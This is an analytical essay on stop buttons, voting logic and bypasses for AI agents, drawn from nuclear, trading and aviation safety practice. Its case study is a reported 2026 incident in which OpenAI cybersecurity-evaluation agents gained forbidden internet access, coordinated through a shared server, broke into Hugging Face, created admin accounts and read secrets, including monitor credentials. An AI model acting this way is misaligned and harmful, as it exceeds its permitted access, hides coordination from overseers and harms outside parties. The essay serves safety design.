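Designers agree much less on what to measure for software agents. An unusually detailed record of a 2026 incident at OpenAI shows which signals the company received and how it responded.

Between July 11 and 13, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and the agents were not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, dates the first warning to late May.

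| Date | Signal | What it measured | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using a shared software server as a message board, and saw forbidden internet access | Agents' messages and outside connections | No general stop |
| June 27 | A security tool detected a port sweep, an attempt to find open network services by trying many in turn | Traffic inside the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that stopping the run was unnecessary |
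| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity made the shared server unavailable, and an alert followed | Whether a service was working | Staff found an intrusion, took the server offline and revoked agents' credentials; cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed a security incident | Harm outside OpenAI | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| July 19, 12:03 UTC | A security tool detected unusual activity involving accounts and permissions | Use of identities and access rights | Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

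Three of these warnings came before the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

After the alert on July 19, staff took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, on OpenAI's own systems. Some were credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool, which an attacker might be able to use to interfere with the next warning.

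The signals were diverse, coming from network connections, server availability, account activity and an outside victim, but OpenAI had no rule for combining them. One team saw the message board in May, on-call security staff dealt with it in June, and incident responders handled the outage in July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not understand the significance of the agents' communication on July 5 and 6. Voting logic needs all its inputs in one place, but these were spread across teams and weeks.

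According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's own account, several layers of Hugging Face's defences produced signals during the attack. Nobody connected them in time, partly because the system did not give the alerts the right level of urgency.

The June decision shows how a person can become part of the voting logic without anyone intending it. The monitoring tool had raised an alarm, but the run would stop only if the on-call staff agreed. That is close to 2oo2, the arrangement most likely to fail on demand. A person is a better judge than a second identical sensor and can dismiss a false alarm that a machine would act on. Here the staff had already established that the activity was real, but they may have thought it was normal for a hacking test. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the technical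 report, objects that the report omits the employees' reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether the staff misread the evidence or followed a poor rule.

### Which signals should have stopped the runs

A designer can sort warnings by how directly they show that an agent has crossed its boundary and by how many harmless explanations each has.

Forbidden internet access alone should have been enough to stop the affected runs. The NRC's principle for building pressure, to use the lowest setpoint compatible with normal operation, works well here. An agent that should have no internet access normally makes no outside connections, so one connection is enough to trigger the shutdown. But OpenAI allowed some research runs limited access to web pages or software packages, so the trigger would need a list of each run's permitted destinations, which the agents must not be able to edit.

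It is uncertain whether a stop in May would have prevented the July break-in. The May activity occurred in other runs, and OpenAI found no evidence linking some of it to the later incident. But the company reports that the model mainly responsible for the break-in was trained while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. An early stop might have interrupted that training and would have given staff a reason to look for the same behaviour elsewhere.

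The port sweep on June 27 is weaker evidence on its own. Scanning a network is a normal step in a hacking exercise, and a trigger that stopped every scan would prevent the evaluation from measuring anything. But the responders also found that agents were using the shared server to communicate and to move through the network. Together, these two different kinds of evidence showed activity outside the assigned task and should have triggered a shutdown. The break-in at Hugging Face came two weeks later, which makes June 27 the clearest missed opportunity.

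A server outage has many innocent causes, so the one on July 4 justified an investigation and perhaps a pause for the jobs producing the load. The investigation found an unauthorised account and signs that someone had gained administrator control of the server. These findings alone justified a full stop. OpenAI cut off the server and the agents' credentials, but allowed cyber evaluations to resume two days later.

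Hugging Face's disclosure on July 16 would have been a poor automatic trigger, because companies often announce security incidents and this one had not yet been tied to OpenAI. Given the earlier warnings, it was a good reason to search OpenAI's records for contact with Hugging Face. Even stopping the runs that day would have come three days after the worst of the attack. The account activity on July 19 was strong enough evidence to justify stopping the runs while staff investigated, because an evaluation does not ordinarily need to use internal systems' permissions in unusual ways.

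These judgements suggest stopping the run after one clear sign that an agent has crossed its boundary, or after two weaker signs of different kinds from the same evaluation. One weak sign would lead to slower operation and more logging. The rule must be able to link signs that appear weeks apart. The message board sighting and the port sweep were about a month apart, and the outage came a week after that, so software that compared only alarms from the same day would have treated them as separate events.

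The burden of false alarms grows with the number of runs. If a company runs 100,000 harmless agent tasks a month and a monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will cause 100 needless stops a month. Requiring a second, independent monitor with the same error rate to agree reduces that to an expected one needless stop every ten months. But if each monitor catches 90% of dangerous runs, requiring both to agree catches only 81%, while letting either one trigger the shutdown catches 99%.

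A hundred needless stops may be acceptable if each interrupts a single test that staff can repeat, but they would be intolerable if each shut down a service with customers waiting. ExploitGym was an internal evaluation, so stopping it would mainly have meant lost computing time and delayed results. That favours letting any one strong signal trigger a stop, limited to the run or evaluation that produced the signal. A company could reasonably require several signals before stopping every agent at once.

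Monitors can also miss the same problem. Two AI monitors that use the same model to read the same record of an agent's work are measuring the same thing, like two pressure sensors in one building. Both may pass the record if the agent's words look innocent. A network monitor outside the agent's machine and the cloud provider's records of who used which permission provide different evidence, but they help only if the agents cannot change the data.

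The usual safety filters could not have provided the shutdown signal in this evaluation. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests, because they would have interfered with the test. Nuclear engineers would call this an operating bypass. The company reports that the classifiers would have flagged the evaluation's output as unsafe. That is probably true, but they would have flagged the intended hacking as well as the break-in, so they could not have distinguished between the two.

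OpenAI also tried auto-review, a system in which another model checks an agent's requests for actions that need extra permission. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident itself, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This result indicates how many dangerous actions the system catches, but not how often it raises false alarms on ordinary work. A designer needs both numbers before choosing the voting logic.

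A similar caution applies to the monitors OpenAI has since extended across more of its research, which examine the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. The company claims that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. But staff improved the detection methods after studying this incident, so it is an easier test than a new incident would be.

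The new response rule may matter more than the new monitors. When a serious alert reaches the safety, security and research teams, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. One signal is therefore enough to trigger a pause by default, whereas in June the run continued unless people decided to stop it. Under the new rule, the on-call staff would have struggled to justify continuing the evaluation on June 27, because their own investigation had already confirmed that the alert was real.

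## Give a person a way to start the shutdown in time

Operators at Three Mile Island switched off the sump pumps more than three hours before the pressure in the building was high enough to close its isolation valves automatically. No set of automatic signals covers every accident, so a person who recognises an accident needs a control that starts the whole protective action. The designer then has to check that this person can act before serious harm occurs, and automate the action if they can't.

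### One command for the whole action

Section 4.17 of IEEE 279-1971 requires that operators be able to start each protective action manually at the level of the whole system, that no single failure prevent the action, and that starting it depend on as little equipment as possible. The AEC's Regulatory Guide 1.62, published in October 1973, describes a way to meet these requirements, using switches in the control room within the operator's easy reach.

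Simple arithmetic supports the AEC's refusal to accept individual valve switches as a substitute. If a containment has 40 isolation valves and an operator takes five seconds to close each one, closing them all takes more than three minutes. If the operator overlooks one valve in a thousand, there is about a 4% chance that at least one of the 40 stays open.

The guide also recommends that a protective action continue to completion once someone starts it. Otherwise, an operator who releases a button too early could leave the isolation boundary half closed. The NRC's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), a draft revision of the guide, allows two exceptions. An interlock that protects equipment may interrupt the sequence, and an operator may intervene when a procedure calls for it, for instance after confirming that the trip was spurious.

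NRC staff told the agency's advisory committee that they wanted to revise the guide partly because it did not cover manual initiation in digital systems. The NRC announced the finished revision in June 2010 in *Final Regulatory Guide*.

The 2008 draft follows IEEE 603-1991. Clause 6.2 of that standard requires the control room to have manual initiation for each division, a redundant set of equipment kept independent of the others. It also calls for as few separate operator actions as possible. These aims can conflict. One button is quickest, but if its wiring joins the divisions, a single electrical fault could spread through all of them. A switch with electrically separate contacts for each division avoids this problem.

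Under clause 5.8.4, operators must be able to see the readings they need from where they work the controls. The crew at Fukushima Daiichi unit 1 lost those readings just when they had to decide whether to open the condenser's valves.

OpenAI's record of July 2026 describes separate shutdown steps and mentions no single command that could have done the whole job. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs on July 19 and had fully blocked new ones by July 20. Early on July 20, they also terminated six programs that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. Staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the model family behind the break-in, but on July 29 they found and stopped one more checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training.

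Some of this was cleanup, which a stop button could not have done. But the command that stops current runs should also block new launches, because a scheduler may otherwise replace each run that staff stop. OpenAI is now developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or task. A reviewer should check that the tool blocks new launches and finishes stopping the runs even if the responder's computer disconnects.

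### What the manual and automatic paths may share

Operators rely on the manual control most when the automatic system has failed, but a fault in equipment the two share can disable both. Suppose the automatic path fails once in 1,000 demands and the manual path, including the operator, fails once in 100. If the failures are independent, both paths fail once in 100,000 demands. If both paths also depend on a shared component that fails once in 2,000 demands, both fail about once in 1,960 demands.

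The AEC therefore preferred that the two paths share only the final devices, such as the valve and the relay that drives it. It also allowed them to share interlocks and the logic that sequences the steps, if operators also had individual controls in the control room. If the shared logic failed, operators could still close the valves and start the pumps one at a time.

The 2008 draft recommends component controls in every case because an operator may need to finish a protective action that has stalled because one valve is stuck. But component controls can interfere with the main command. According to the NRC's *BTP 7-19* (2012), clause 7.2 of IEEE 603-1991 prohibits manual controls from defeating either initiation for the whole division or the plant's protection against single failures.

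A manual shutdown button that sends its signal through the same computers as the automatic logic could meet the single-failure criterion, because the NRC does not count a common-cause failure in a digital system as a single failure. But a programming error that froze those computers would also disable the button. The draft therefore recommends connecting manual controls downstream of the digital system's outputs, so that the command reaches the equipment without passing through the computers.

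Branch Technical Position 7-19 is the NRC's review guidance on common-cause failures in digital systems. Under the 2024 version, the main control room must have displays and controls that are unlikely to fail from the same software fault as the digital safety system. Operators use them to start the plant's most important safety functions, including containment isolation. This equipment need not be hardwired or meet the full standards for safety equipment, so a simple, separate digital device could be enough. An applicant may also propose a different approach if it keeps the plant just as safe.

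The displays need this independence as much as the buttons do, because an operator looking at a frozen screen may see no reason to press a button. A draft of the same guidance, the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2020), treats displays and manual controls together as a fourth layer of defence, after the control system, the reactor trip and the systems that limit an accident's consequences.

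The equivalent for an AI agent is a stop command that does not pass through anything the agent could have broken or taken over. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to a cluster, a group of machines managed together, in OpenAI's research environment. A kill command that relied on that cluster's own management software would have been unreliable from then on.

### Emergency stops and accidental operation

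Unlike a nuclear operator, someone who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a conveyor may have no training, procedures or instruments, and only a second or two to act. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, therefore requires that a single action start the stop. The stop must be available in every operating mode and take priority over all other commands. The button is red, on a yellow background where there is room for one, so people can recognise it on a machine they have never used. The standard treats the emergency stop as a backup to guards and other protective measures, since it works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button.

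An unplugged portable controller still has a red button, and a worker could waste several seconds pressing it. Designers can use a button that lights up only when it is live, or store disconnected controllers out of sight. A software dashboard can mislead in the same way if its "stop" button stays on the screen after the connection has failed or the user's permission has expired. A reviewer can check this by asking an on-call employee who did not build the system to find the control and stop a test agent at an inconvenient hour.

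Controls that are easy to reach are also easy to press by mistake. A raised collar or hinged cover protects against accidental contact, and requiring a second step makes it less likely that a confused operator will trigger the wrong action. Controls need more protection when an unwanted action would do more harm. In the standard technical specifications that the NRC publishes for Westinghouse reactors, either of two switches starts emergency core cooling, but an operator must turn two switches together to start the containment spray. An unnecessary spray would drench equipment throughout the building.

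A cover might delay a shutdown by about one second, a login with a security key by about one minute, and a second person's approval by about ten minutes or more at night. Software designers often require the login and the approval too readily, because most software commands can wait.

For AI agents, it is usually better to make a mistaken stop easy to recover from than to make stopping difficult. A pause that keeps the agent's state needs only one action, because a mistaken pause causes only a short delay. Termination destroys that state, so a confirmation showing which agents it will affect is worth the few seconds it takes. If the agents are already deleting files, the operator can pause them first and then read the confirmation.

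### Time available and time required

A good control is useless if the person reaches it too late. NUREG-1852, a 2007 NRC report on the actions that operators take by hand during a fire, gives a method for checking this. ANSI/ANS-58.8, an American Nuclear Society standard, sets time criteria for safety-related operator actions more generally. The basic test is:

time available > detection + diagnosis + decision + action + margin

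The time available runs from the start of the hazard until the damage becomes unacceptable. In a reactor, engineers calculate it from how quickly the water boils away or the pressure rises. Detection lasts until someone receives a usable warning, so it includes delays from slow sensors and unread alarms. Diagnosis is working out what the warning means, and deciding includes finding whoever has to agree. Action includes travelling to the control, using it and waiting for the equipment to respond.

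Engineers should measure these times with real crews, because designers tend to imagine an operator who is already looking at the right screen. NUREG-1852 distinguishes a feasible action, which the crew can complete in the time available, from one that is also reliable. A successful rehearsal shows that the action is feasible, but reliability requires extra time for conditions the rehearsal left out, such as smoke, a missing colleague or a second emergency.

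Suppose a leak leaves 40 minutes before it causes serious damage. In a rehearsal, the crew needs 6 minutes to detect it, 10 to diagnose it, 3 to decide and 3 to close the valves, for a total of 22. The remaining 18 minutes would cover a diagnosis that took twice as long, but not if the crew also had to wait ten minutes for a supervisor. A purge valve that must close in five seconds doesn't need this calculation, because no person could act that quickly.

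Under the NRC's 2008 draft, when a protective action depends on people alone, an operator normally has 30 minutes to analyse the problem and respond, unless the designers specifically justify a different time. The designers must also consider the conditions in which operators will have to act and the displays they will need.

The half hour in the NRC's draft is the time normally available before the plant requires an action, whereas OpenAI's new procedure gives staff up to half an hour to respond to a page, however quickly the harm is growing.

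### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

When a trading program malfunctioned at the American brokerage firm Knight Capital on August 1, 2012, staff used up most of the time they had to respond looking for the cause. According to an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight had left an old, defective function in the program, which sent customers' orders to the market. The firm installed new code incorrectly in late July, and some orders then triggered the old function, which could not tell when an order had been filled and kept sending more.

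While processing 212 small customer orders, the program made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. Knight traded over 397 million shares and eventually lost more than $460 million.

That is an average of about $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The average is rough because Knight's final loss depended on the prices at which it later sold the unwanted shares. At that rate, a button cover that took one second to lift would have cost about $170,000, a reasonable price for avoiding an accidental shutdown. Waiting ten minutes for a second person's approval would have cost about $100 million.

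To keep the loss to $20 million at that average rate, Knight's staff would have had to notice the problem, understand it and stop the program within about two minutes. Few teams could do that reliably, but an automatic limit on orders or losses could stop the program in time, so trading firms now combine such limits with manual kill switches.

Knight could have acted earlier. Before the market opened, its computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This activated the old function on those servers too and increased the losses.

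To stop the losses, the staff needed to know only that the program was sending orders it should not send, not why. Cutting the whole program off from the market would have left Knight with unwanted shares and unable to serve some customers, but it would have kept those holdings from growing while engineers looked for the fault. A stop procedure should therefore require only the diagnosis needed to choose which stop to use.

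### OpenAI's one-hour procedure

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) sets out the company's new timetable. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text it produces at each step. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after this system first flags concerning activity. If the activity probably violates a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity.

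The hour does not include the time it takes to detect the harmful activity or to stop the agents. In the comparison below, the hour starts when the harmful activity starts, which is the best case.

| Start | End | Time between | Result of a stop after one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight: the market opens | The faulty trading ends | 45 minutes | 15 minutes too late |
| Hugging Face, July 11: a server gives agents its credentials | Agents post credentials on their message board | 26 minutes | 34 minutes too late |
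| Hugging Face, July 11: agents run their first command on a server | They have taken cloud credentials from several servers | 1 hour 51 minutes | 51 minutes to spare |
| Hugging Face, July 11–12: agents can run code on one server program | They have administrator-level access across several clusters | Under 13 hours | Up to about 12 hours to spare |
| OpenAI, July 19: a security tool raises an alert | Agents read 956 stored secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes to spare |

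The margin seems comfortable for preventing agents from taking over several clusters, but there is none for preventing them from sharing stolen credentials. Agents in other evaluations later reused a credential from the message board, so after 26 minutes the response had to cover every run that could read the board, not just the run that took the credential. A designer should calculate the time available separately for each kind of harm, because the stop may need a wider scope as time passes.

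On July 19, the second half of the procedure alone could have prevented the theft. If OpenAI staff had treated the 12:03 alert as a page and paused the runs by 12:33, they would have acted more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. Faster detection was therefore less important than a rule requiring staff to pause the runs sooner.

That day's alert came from a conventional security tool. The monitors that examine a model's reasoning did not run on these evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so a 30-minute limit on their alerts would not have helped. The company now requires them for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For other tool use, it requires them only for the more capable Astra models. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring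 adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so there is a financial reason to leave some work unmonitored.

Detection could also take much longer than half an hour if an agent's written reasoning looks harmless. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites research by Anthropic and others showing that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning. The monitors also examine actions, which gives some protection if the reasoning is misleading.

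The 13-hour figure comes from one intrusion by one generation of models, and later agents may work faster. Agents working ten times as fast would finish the same intrusion in 78 minutes, so a one-hour procedure would leave 18 minutes to detect the activity and carry out the stop. OpenAI should therefore recalculate the margin for each new model, using the speed its agents reach in tests. The present limits are reasonable for an intrusion at July's pace but far too slow for anything like Knight's trading program.

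### Stopping by default

A pause is now the default at OpenAI, but a person still has to carry it out. OpenAI reported on August 26 that it was still working on infrastructure to terminate evaluations when paged staff do not respond. Until that infrastructure works, the agents will keep running if the engineer is asleep or has a dead phone battery.

A software timer would solve this by pausing the agents 30 minutes after the page unless a responder had cleared the alert. If staff miss 5% of the pages for severe alerts, the agents currently keep running each time. With the timer, they would pause instead. Most of these pauses would probably be needless, but in an internal evaluation, a needless pause is much better than letting the agents continue after a severe alert that nobody has checked.

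The timer also makes the decision to clear an alert more important. Staff who see many false alarms and know that each pause delays their colleagues may start clearing alerts too quickly. OpenAI's standard of proof, "conclusively", is demanding, but responders judge for themselves whether they have met it. Requiring them to record their evidence, and having another team review a sample each month, would expose careless decisions without slowing the response. Occasional test alerts would show whether staff still investigate properly.

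In a stronger version of the rule, the software pauses the agents as soon as it pages the staff, who spend the next half hour deciding whether to let the agents continue. This often costs little. If a chip costs $3 an hour, stopping 1,000 of them for half an hour wastes $1,500. Even stopping a training run on 100,000 chips wastes $150,000, not counting the work of restarting it.

Waiting is easier to justify when a pause could do damage, such as halfway through a database migration, or when the monitor is new and nobody knows its false-alarm rate. Frequent interruptions may also lead a research team to ask for less sensitive monitors, which would be worse than a short delay. A compromise is to immediately remove the agent's network access and ability to write files, then allow the half hour for investigation. This protects outsiders while the agent keeps its record, although a task that depends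 on the network will still fail.

An immediate pause is preferable for the alerts covered by OpenAI's rule, because they concern probable violations of a critical security boundary and the paused work is mostly training and testing that staff can resume. A company running agents for customers would have more reason to start with the compromise.

### Shutdown without a person

OpenAI plans to go further and is building a tiered response to misaligned behaviour, with the stated goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It has not defined "severe" in detail, but the time calculation offers a useful definition. An issue belongs in the automatic tier if people could not detect, diagnose and stop it with time to spare before the harm became unacceptable. Deleting backups would qualify because it can take seconds. Using stolen credentials on another company's systems would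 also qualify, because the credentials can spread to other agents within half an hour. An agent that quietly copies an answer from a public website may be misbehaving, but a person has time to examine the case.

Nuclear plants use automatic shutdown for fast accidents, although it can be wrong and nobody may understand why it happened. Some engineers would keep a person in charge of every shutdown for that reason. Plants instead reduce the risk with voting logic and tests, and they keep a manual control for accidents that the automatic system does not detect. An autonomous shutdown for agents needs the same backup, and the manual command should work even if the monitor has crashed. Staff will use the command less often as the automation improves, so they will need drills to stay familiar with it.

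A defect in the monitor could also stop healthy systems. The NRC's guidance on digital systems covers common-cause failures of this kind, in which a shared fault makes equipment operate when nothing is wrong. At an AI company, one bad software update could make the monitor shut down every agent at once, including those customers depend on.

Limiting the monitor's authority reduces that risk. The monitor could be allowed to stop any single evaluation, and any other runs that share its message channels or credentials, while a person decides whether to stop every agent in the company. The company would need to rehearse that decision, because if harm could spread across all its agents faster than an on-call manager can answer a page, the wider stop has to be automatic too.

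## Control overrides and bypasses

On July 25, 1978, staff reviewing procedures at Millstone 2 discovered that operators had been ventilating the containment at intervals since May 1 with no automatic isolation on the purge lines. When the operators overrode the high-radiation signal, they also blocked all the other isolation signals. Each line had two 48-inch (1.2-metre) valves, and the operators had overridden the signals to both, so the second valve provided no automatic backup.

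According to the NRC, the plant's designers included the override so that operators could reopen the valves after an accident and run certain safety equipment. Operators were instead using it during normal operation, when an accident could still happen and they needed the other signals.

At Salem 1, operators pressed the reset buttons only after checking that the level of radioactive particles in the containment air was acceptable. That was a reasonable ground for overriding the radiation signal, but the buttons also blocked the emergency cooling system's signal, to which the particle level was irrelevant.

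The releases at both plants stayed within regulatory limits, according to the NRC's *Containment Purging During Normal Plant Operation* (1978), a letter to reactor owners. But the agency worried that a pipe could break during a purge. Contaminated steam could then have escaped through the open ducts, and the loss of pressure in the building could have weakened the emergency cooling, which depends partly on that pressure.

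### One override for one signal

The NRC blamed poor management control, inadequate procedures and possible design faults. It gave owners 30 days to commit to stop purging while their reactors were operating, or to justify continuing. A plant could purge for at most 90 hours a year while NRC staff reviewed its justification. That is about 1% of the year, so if an accident happened at a random time, there would be about a 1% chance that the valves were open.

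Owners also had to review every safety circuit that included a manual override. Overriding one signal was not allowed to block any other. The control had to have physical features, such as a key lock, that helped managers restrict its use, and an alarm had to indicate the override for every system it affected. Staff were not to bypass a circuit's signal until they had checked the circuit.

Whether an override blocks one signal or all of them depends on where the block sits in the circuit. Suppose a purge valve closes on high radiation (R), high building pressure (P) or an emergency cooling signal (S):

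- Coarse override: close = (R or P or S) and not override
- Narrow override: close = (R and not override) or P or S

The coarse circuit blocks the combined signal, as at Millstone. With the narrow circuit, the valve still closes if a pipe breaks during the purge. An even narrower design would leave the radiation signal connected and raise its setpoint slightly above the level operators had measured, so a further rise would close the valve.

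The repairs took time. An NRC inspection in 1978 found that a feature of Millstone's protection system conflicted with the plant's commitment to IEEE 279. Udy (1980) reported in *Electrical, Instrumentation and Control Aspects of the Override of Containment Purge Valve*, an interim review for the NRC, that the override switches still had no covers and that using them still set off no alarm. Lights showed each valve's position, but an operator would have had to infer from them that the protection was off.

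The owner proposed to lock the purge valves shut whenever the reactor was operating and to disconnect the emergency cooling signal from them. This satisfied the rule because only the radiation signal remained, so an override could not block any others. The solution is sound as long as the valves stay locked. Udy still wanted covers and an alarm because the valves could open during a shutdown, when operators could override the one remaining signal. The NRC now requires plants to seal purge valves closed during operation if the valves do not meet its operability criteria, and to verify at least every 31 days that they are shut.

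Salem's owner had changed the plant's circuits by January 1980, but Lainas (1980), in *Salem Units 1 & 2*, listed remaining work, including spring-loaded button covers within 30 days and a system-level alarm within 90.

### Why designers allow a block at all

Some equipment cannot start with all its protection active. For example, a pump that trips on low flow cannot start unless the trip is bypassed, because there is no flow until the pump runs. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives this example in *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*. AIChE's *Bypassing a Safety System Can Have Serious Consequences* (2017) recommends keeping such bypasses short and using reviewed procedures with alternative safeguards.

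Control Engineering's *When should you bypass your safety system?*, however, questions removing protection during start-up, noting that engineers have always considered start-ups and shutdowns the most dangerous periods in a process plant. Designers usually choose trip limits for steady running and leave the start-up sequence to a written procedure. For the pump, a better solution is a timer that allows, say, 20 seconds without flow and then restores the trip. Chevron's bypass standard exempts start-up overrides that end automatically after a time delay, presumably because nobody has to remember to remove them.

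In other cases, the trip protects a machine when keeping it running matters more to the plant than preserving it. The NRC divides the trips on emergency diesel generators and safety pumps into essential ones, which respond to real threats to the equipment, and nonessential ones, most of which keep it within the narrow range where it performs best. Running outside that range is acceptable in an emergency. A generator that overheats slightly may wear out sooner, but stopping it could leave the cooling pumps without power.

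### Bypasses that end automatically

Clause 6.6 of IEEE 603-1991 requires the safety system to prevent anyone from activating an operating bypass when plant conditions do not permit it. If conditions change so that an active bypass is no longer permitted, the system must automatically remove the bypass, restore the conditions that permit it, or start the protective action. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) interprets automatic removal to mean that the reactor operator "shall have no role in such removal".

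Millstone 2 had a bypass of this kind alongside its faulty override. Operators could block the low-pressure signal for emergency cooling if at least three of four channels showed reactor coolant pressure below 1,735 psi, and the block lifted when two channels rose above that value. At that point no more than two channels could still be below it, so the block could not stay in place after the condition for it had ended. Udy objected only that the buttons had no covers.

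Automatic removal matters because a plant with a forgotten bypass runs normally until it needs the protective function. Otherwise, operators would have to remember to remove the bypass during start-up, when they are busiest.

### Repairs and time limits

A maintenance bypass cannot always end automatically, because the equipment may be disassembled. Clause 6.7 of IEEE 603-1991 instead requires the remaining equipment to perform the safety function and still meet the single-failure criterion. A system with only two channels has no spare when one is bypassed, so the standard makes an exception if the bypass is short enough to have little effect on reliability.

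Millstone's key switches for testing sensors are a good example of bypass design. They changed the voting logic from two-out-of-four (2oo4) to two-out-of-three (2oo3), allowed only one channel to be bypassed at a time, set off an alarm, and left all other signals working.

In the earlier voting example, a 2oo3 system fails about once in 1,160 demands, but about once in 51 while one channel is bypassed. If technicians bypass a channel for eight hours each month, the average over the year is about one failure in 940 demands. If they forget to remove one bypass for a month, the yearly average is about one in 410. Routine testing therefore adds little risk, and most of the risk comes from bypasses left in place after the job is finished.

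IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, requires operators to set a maximum time for a bypass. Clause 16.2.4, as quoted by Instrumentation Tools, allows a plant to keep running with a device bypassed only if a hazards analysis has shown that compensating measures reduce the risk enough. A typical measure is to station someone at a gauge who has a radio and the authority to stop the process.

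As with any manual shutdown, that person must have enough time to detect the problem, decide and act. Someone watching the level gauge can replace the automatic trip on a tank that would take 20 minutes to overflow. A chemical reaction that could run out of control in 30 seconds leaves too little time, so the plant should stop for the repair.

Authorisation should involve somebody other than the technician who wants the bypass. The NRC accepts administrative control if only qualified staff can reach the bypass controls and the control room operator gives permission. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* recommends passwords for bypasses in programmable equipment and caution in approving any bypass while the plant is unstable. The policy at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory, grades bypasses to set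 the level of approval each needs, and requires a log that auditors can check. Grading avoids sending every sensor test to a senior manager, who would soon approve the requests without reading them.

Expiry dates need enforcement too. The *Interlock Bypass Procedure* at Jefferson Lab, an American particle accelerator centre, requires staff to remove each bypass by its recorded date or change the date before it passes. An electronic list of active bypasses sends emails automatically. This system is better than a paper tag, but someone can still keep extending the date without repairing anything. Requiring a second person to approve each extension would make that harder.

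### Making a bypass visible

The operators at Millstone and Salem could have corrected their mistake if a display had shown which protective functions they had lost. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC adopted a rule requiring automatic indication of the bypassed and operable status of safety systems. Regulatory Guide 1.47 describes how to provide this indication. The NRC announced the current revision in its *Notice of Issuance of Regulatory Guide* (2010), and its staff found no issues with it in the *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*.

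The guide calls for system-level indication because an operator who reads that "valve 14 is closed" may not realise that an emergency generator has lost its cooling water. Schwencer (1984), in *Bypassed and Inoperable Status Indication for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems*, raised this problem with the owner of the River Bend plant in Louisiana. Bypassing one train of the plant's standby cooling water produced no system-level warning for the diesel generator it cooled. The owner argued that the normal water supply might still cool the generator. The NRC staff agreed, but would not let the plant count on equipment that did not meet safety standards. They accepted a separate "degraded" label for this condition, provided the control room displayed it continuously.

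They also wanted the display to work automatically whenever a bypass was likely more than once a year. Their research had shown that status boards updated by hand were especially prone to error. Staff at nuclear plants had been removing the wrong systems from service or returning systems to service that did not work. Schwencer conceded that automating every indication would be impractical, and in some cases allowed manual indicators and a test before return to service.

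Operators also need a way to remove a bypass if its display or data connection fails. In a process plant, they often set bypasses from a computer that communicates with the safety system. The consultancy Kenexis recommends a separate key switch that removes all bypasses even when the connection is down. Without the switch, the safety system would have to cancel every bypass when it lost contact with the computer, which could shut the plant down if a sensor was out for repair.

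### The Boeing 737 MAX cutout switches

An override can also be too broad and disable a tool that the operator needs. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function called MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In its original form, MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings made it repeatedly push the nose down on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

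Pilots could stop MCAS with two cutout switches beside the throttles. On the previous generation of the 737, one switch disconnected the automatic commands to the stabiliser and the other disconnected the electric trim switches on the pilots' control columns. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both. A pilot who used the switches to stop MCAS therefore had to move the stabiliser by hand, with a wheel connected to it by cables.

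This worked on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when the crew used the cutout switches and landed safely. On the Ethiopian flight, the pilots used the switches while the stabiliser was still set to push the nose down. The aircraft was flying very fast, which increased the force on the stabiliser, and the first officer could not move it with the wheel. The flight recorder later captured two brief nose-up commands from the electric trim switches, so the crew had apparently reconnected the power. MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later, and the aircraft crashed within about half a minute.

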